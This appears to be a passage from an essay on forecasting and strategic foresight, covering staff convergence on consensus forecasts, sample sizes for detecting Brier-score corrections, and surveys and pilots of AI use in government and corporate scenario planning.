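This model nearly copies the consensus, and after consulting it the staff lost almost nine-tenths of the information they could have added. Moving closer to the consensus wouldn't by itself prove a loss. If everyone had moved exactly halfway to the consensus on every question, the correction would have been 0.0060 and the added information still 0.0036, because the organization could have recovered the original views by doubling each view's distance from the consensus. Staff lose information when they give up good departures from the consensus more readily than bad ones.

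A company can measure the gap with a few dozen questions, but it needs many more to measure the correction. If the best mixture would improve the consensus forecast's Brier score by a proportion *r*, the company needs roughly 8/*r* independent questions for an 80 percent chance of detecting the correction. That is 160 questions for an improvement of 5 percent, about what Bridgewater's system achieved, and 800 for 1 percent. A small company could pool its results over several years or with other firms. It should test any weights on later questions than the ones it used to estimate them, as in the studies of market prices.

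### What planners do now

The fullest account of current practice is the World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025), a survey of 167 foresight practitioners in 55 countries, conducted with the OECD. Two-thirds of them used AI in mid-2025. Of those who did, 69 percent used it for trend analysis, 63 percent for developing scenarios and 60 percent for horizon scanning, the search for early signs of change. Most used it to gather and summarize material. Some also used it to challenge their own ideas or look for blind spots, but very few had built it into the whole foresight process.

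The practitioners mainly valued AI for saving time, which 39 percent of users named as a benefit. Only 7 percent mentioned better quality or broader scope. The most common complaint, at 30 percent, was that the output was unreliable, shallow or unoriginal. Some said that models struggle to identify unlikely signals and disruptions because they draw on existing knowledge. These are impressions from members of foresight networks, and the survey didn't compare plans made with and without AI. The survey report suggests running different AI tools in parallel to check results, which would catch mistakes made by one model but not an assumption shared by all the models.

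Picavet, Maroni and colleagues report in *Human machine collaboration for strategy foresight* that an Australian state government's pilot of language models demonstrated AI's potential to improve scenario generation. *Outsmarting uncertainty*, a summary from the researchers' university, QUT, gives a saving of 60 percent in its headline. If scenarios took fewer resources to produce, an agency could consider more futures, but several of them could be versions of the future it already expects. To check for this, the agency could have its staff write scenarios separately for the same problem. Managers could then identify which scenarios contradict something in the current plan, without knowing which ones the model wrote.

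Other governments have published scenarios about AI, though they may not have used AI to write them. Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI* (2026) contains four, which it offers as tools for questioning assumptions rather than as predictions. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five, intended to help officials develop policies that would work in any of them.
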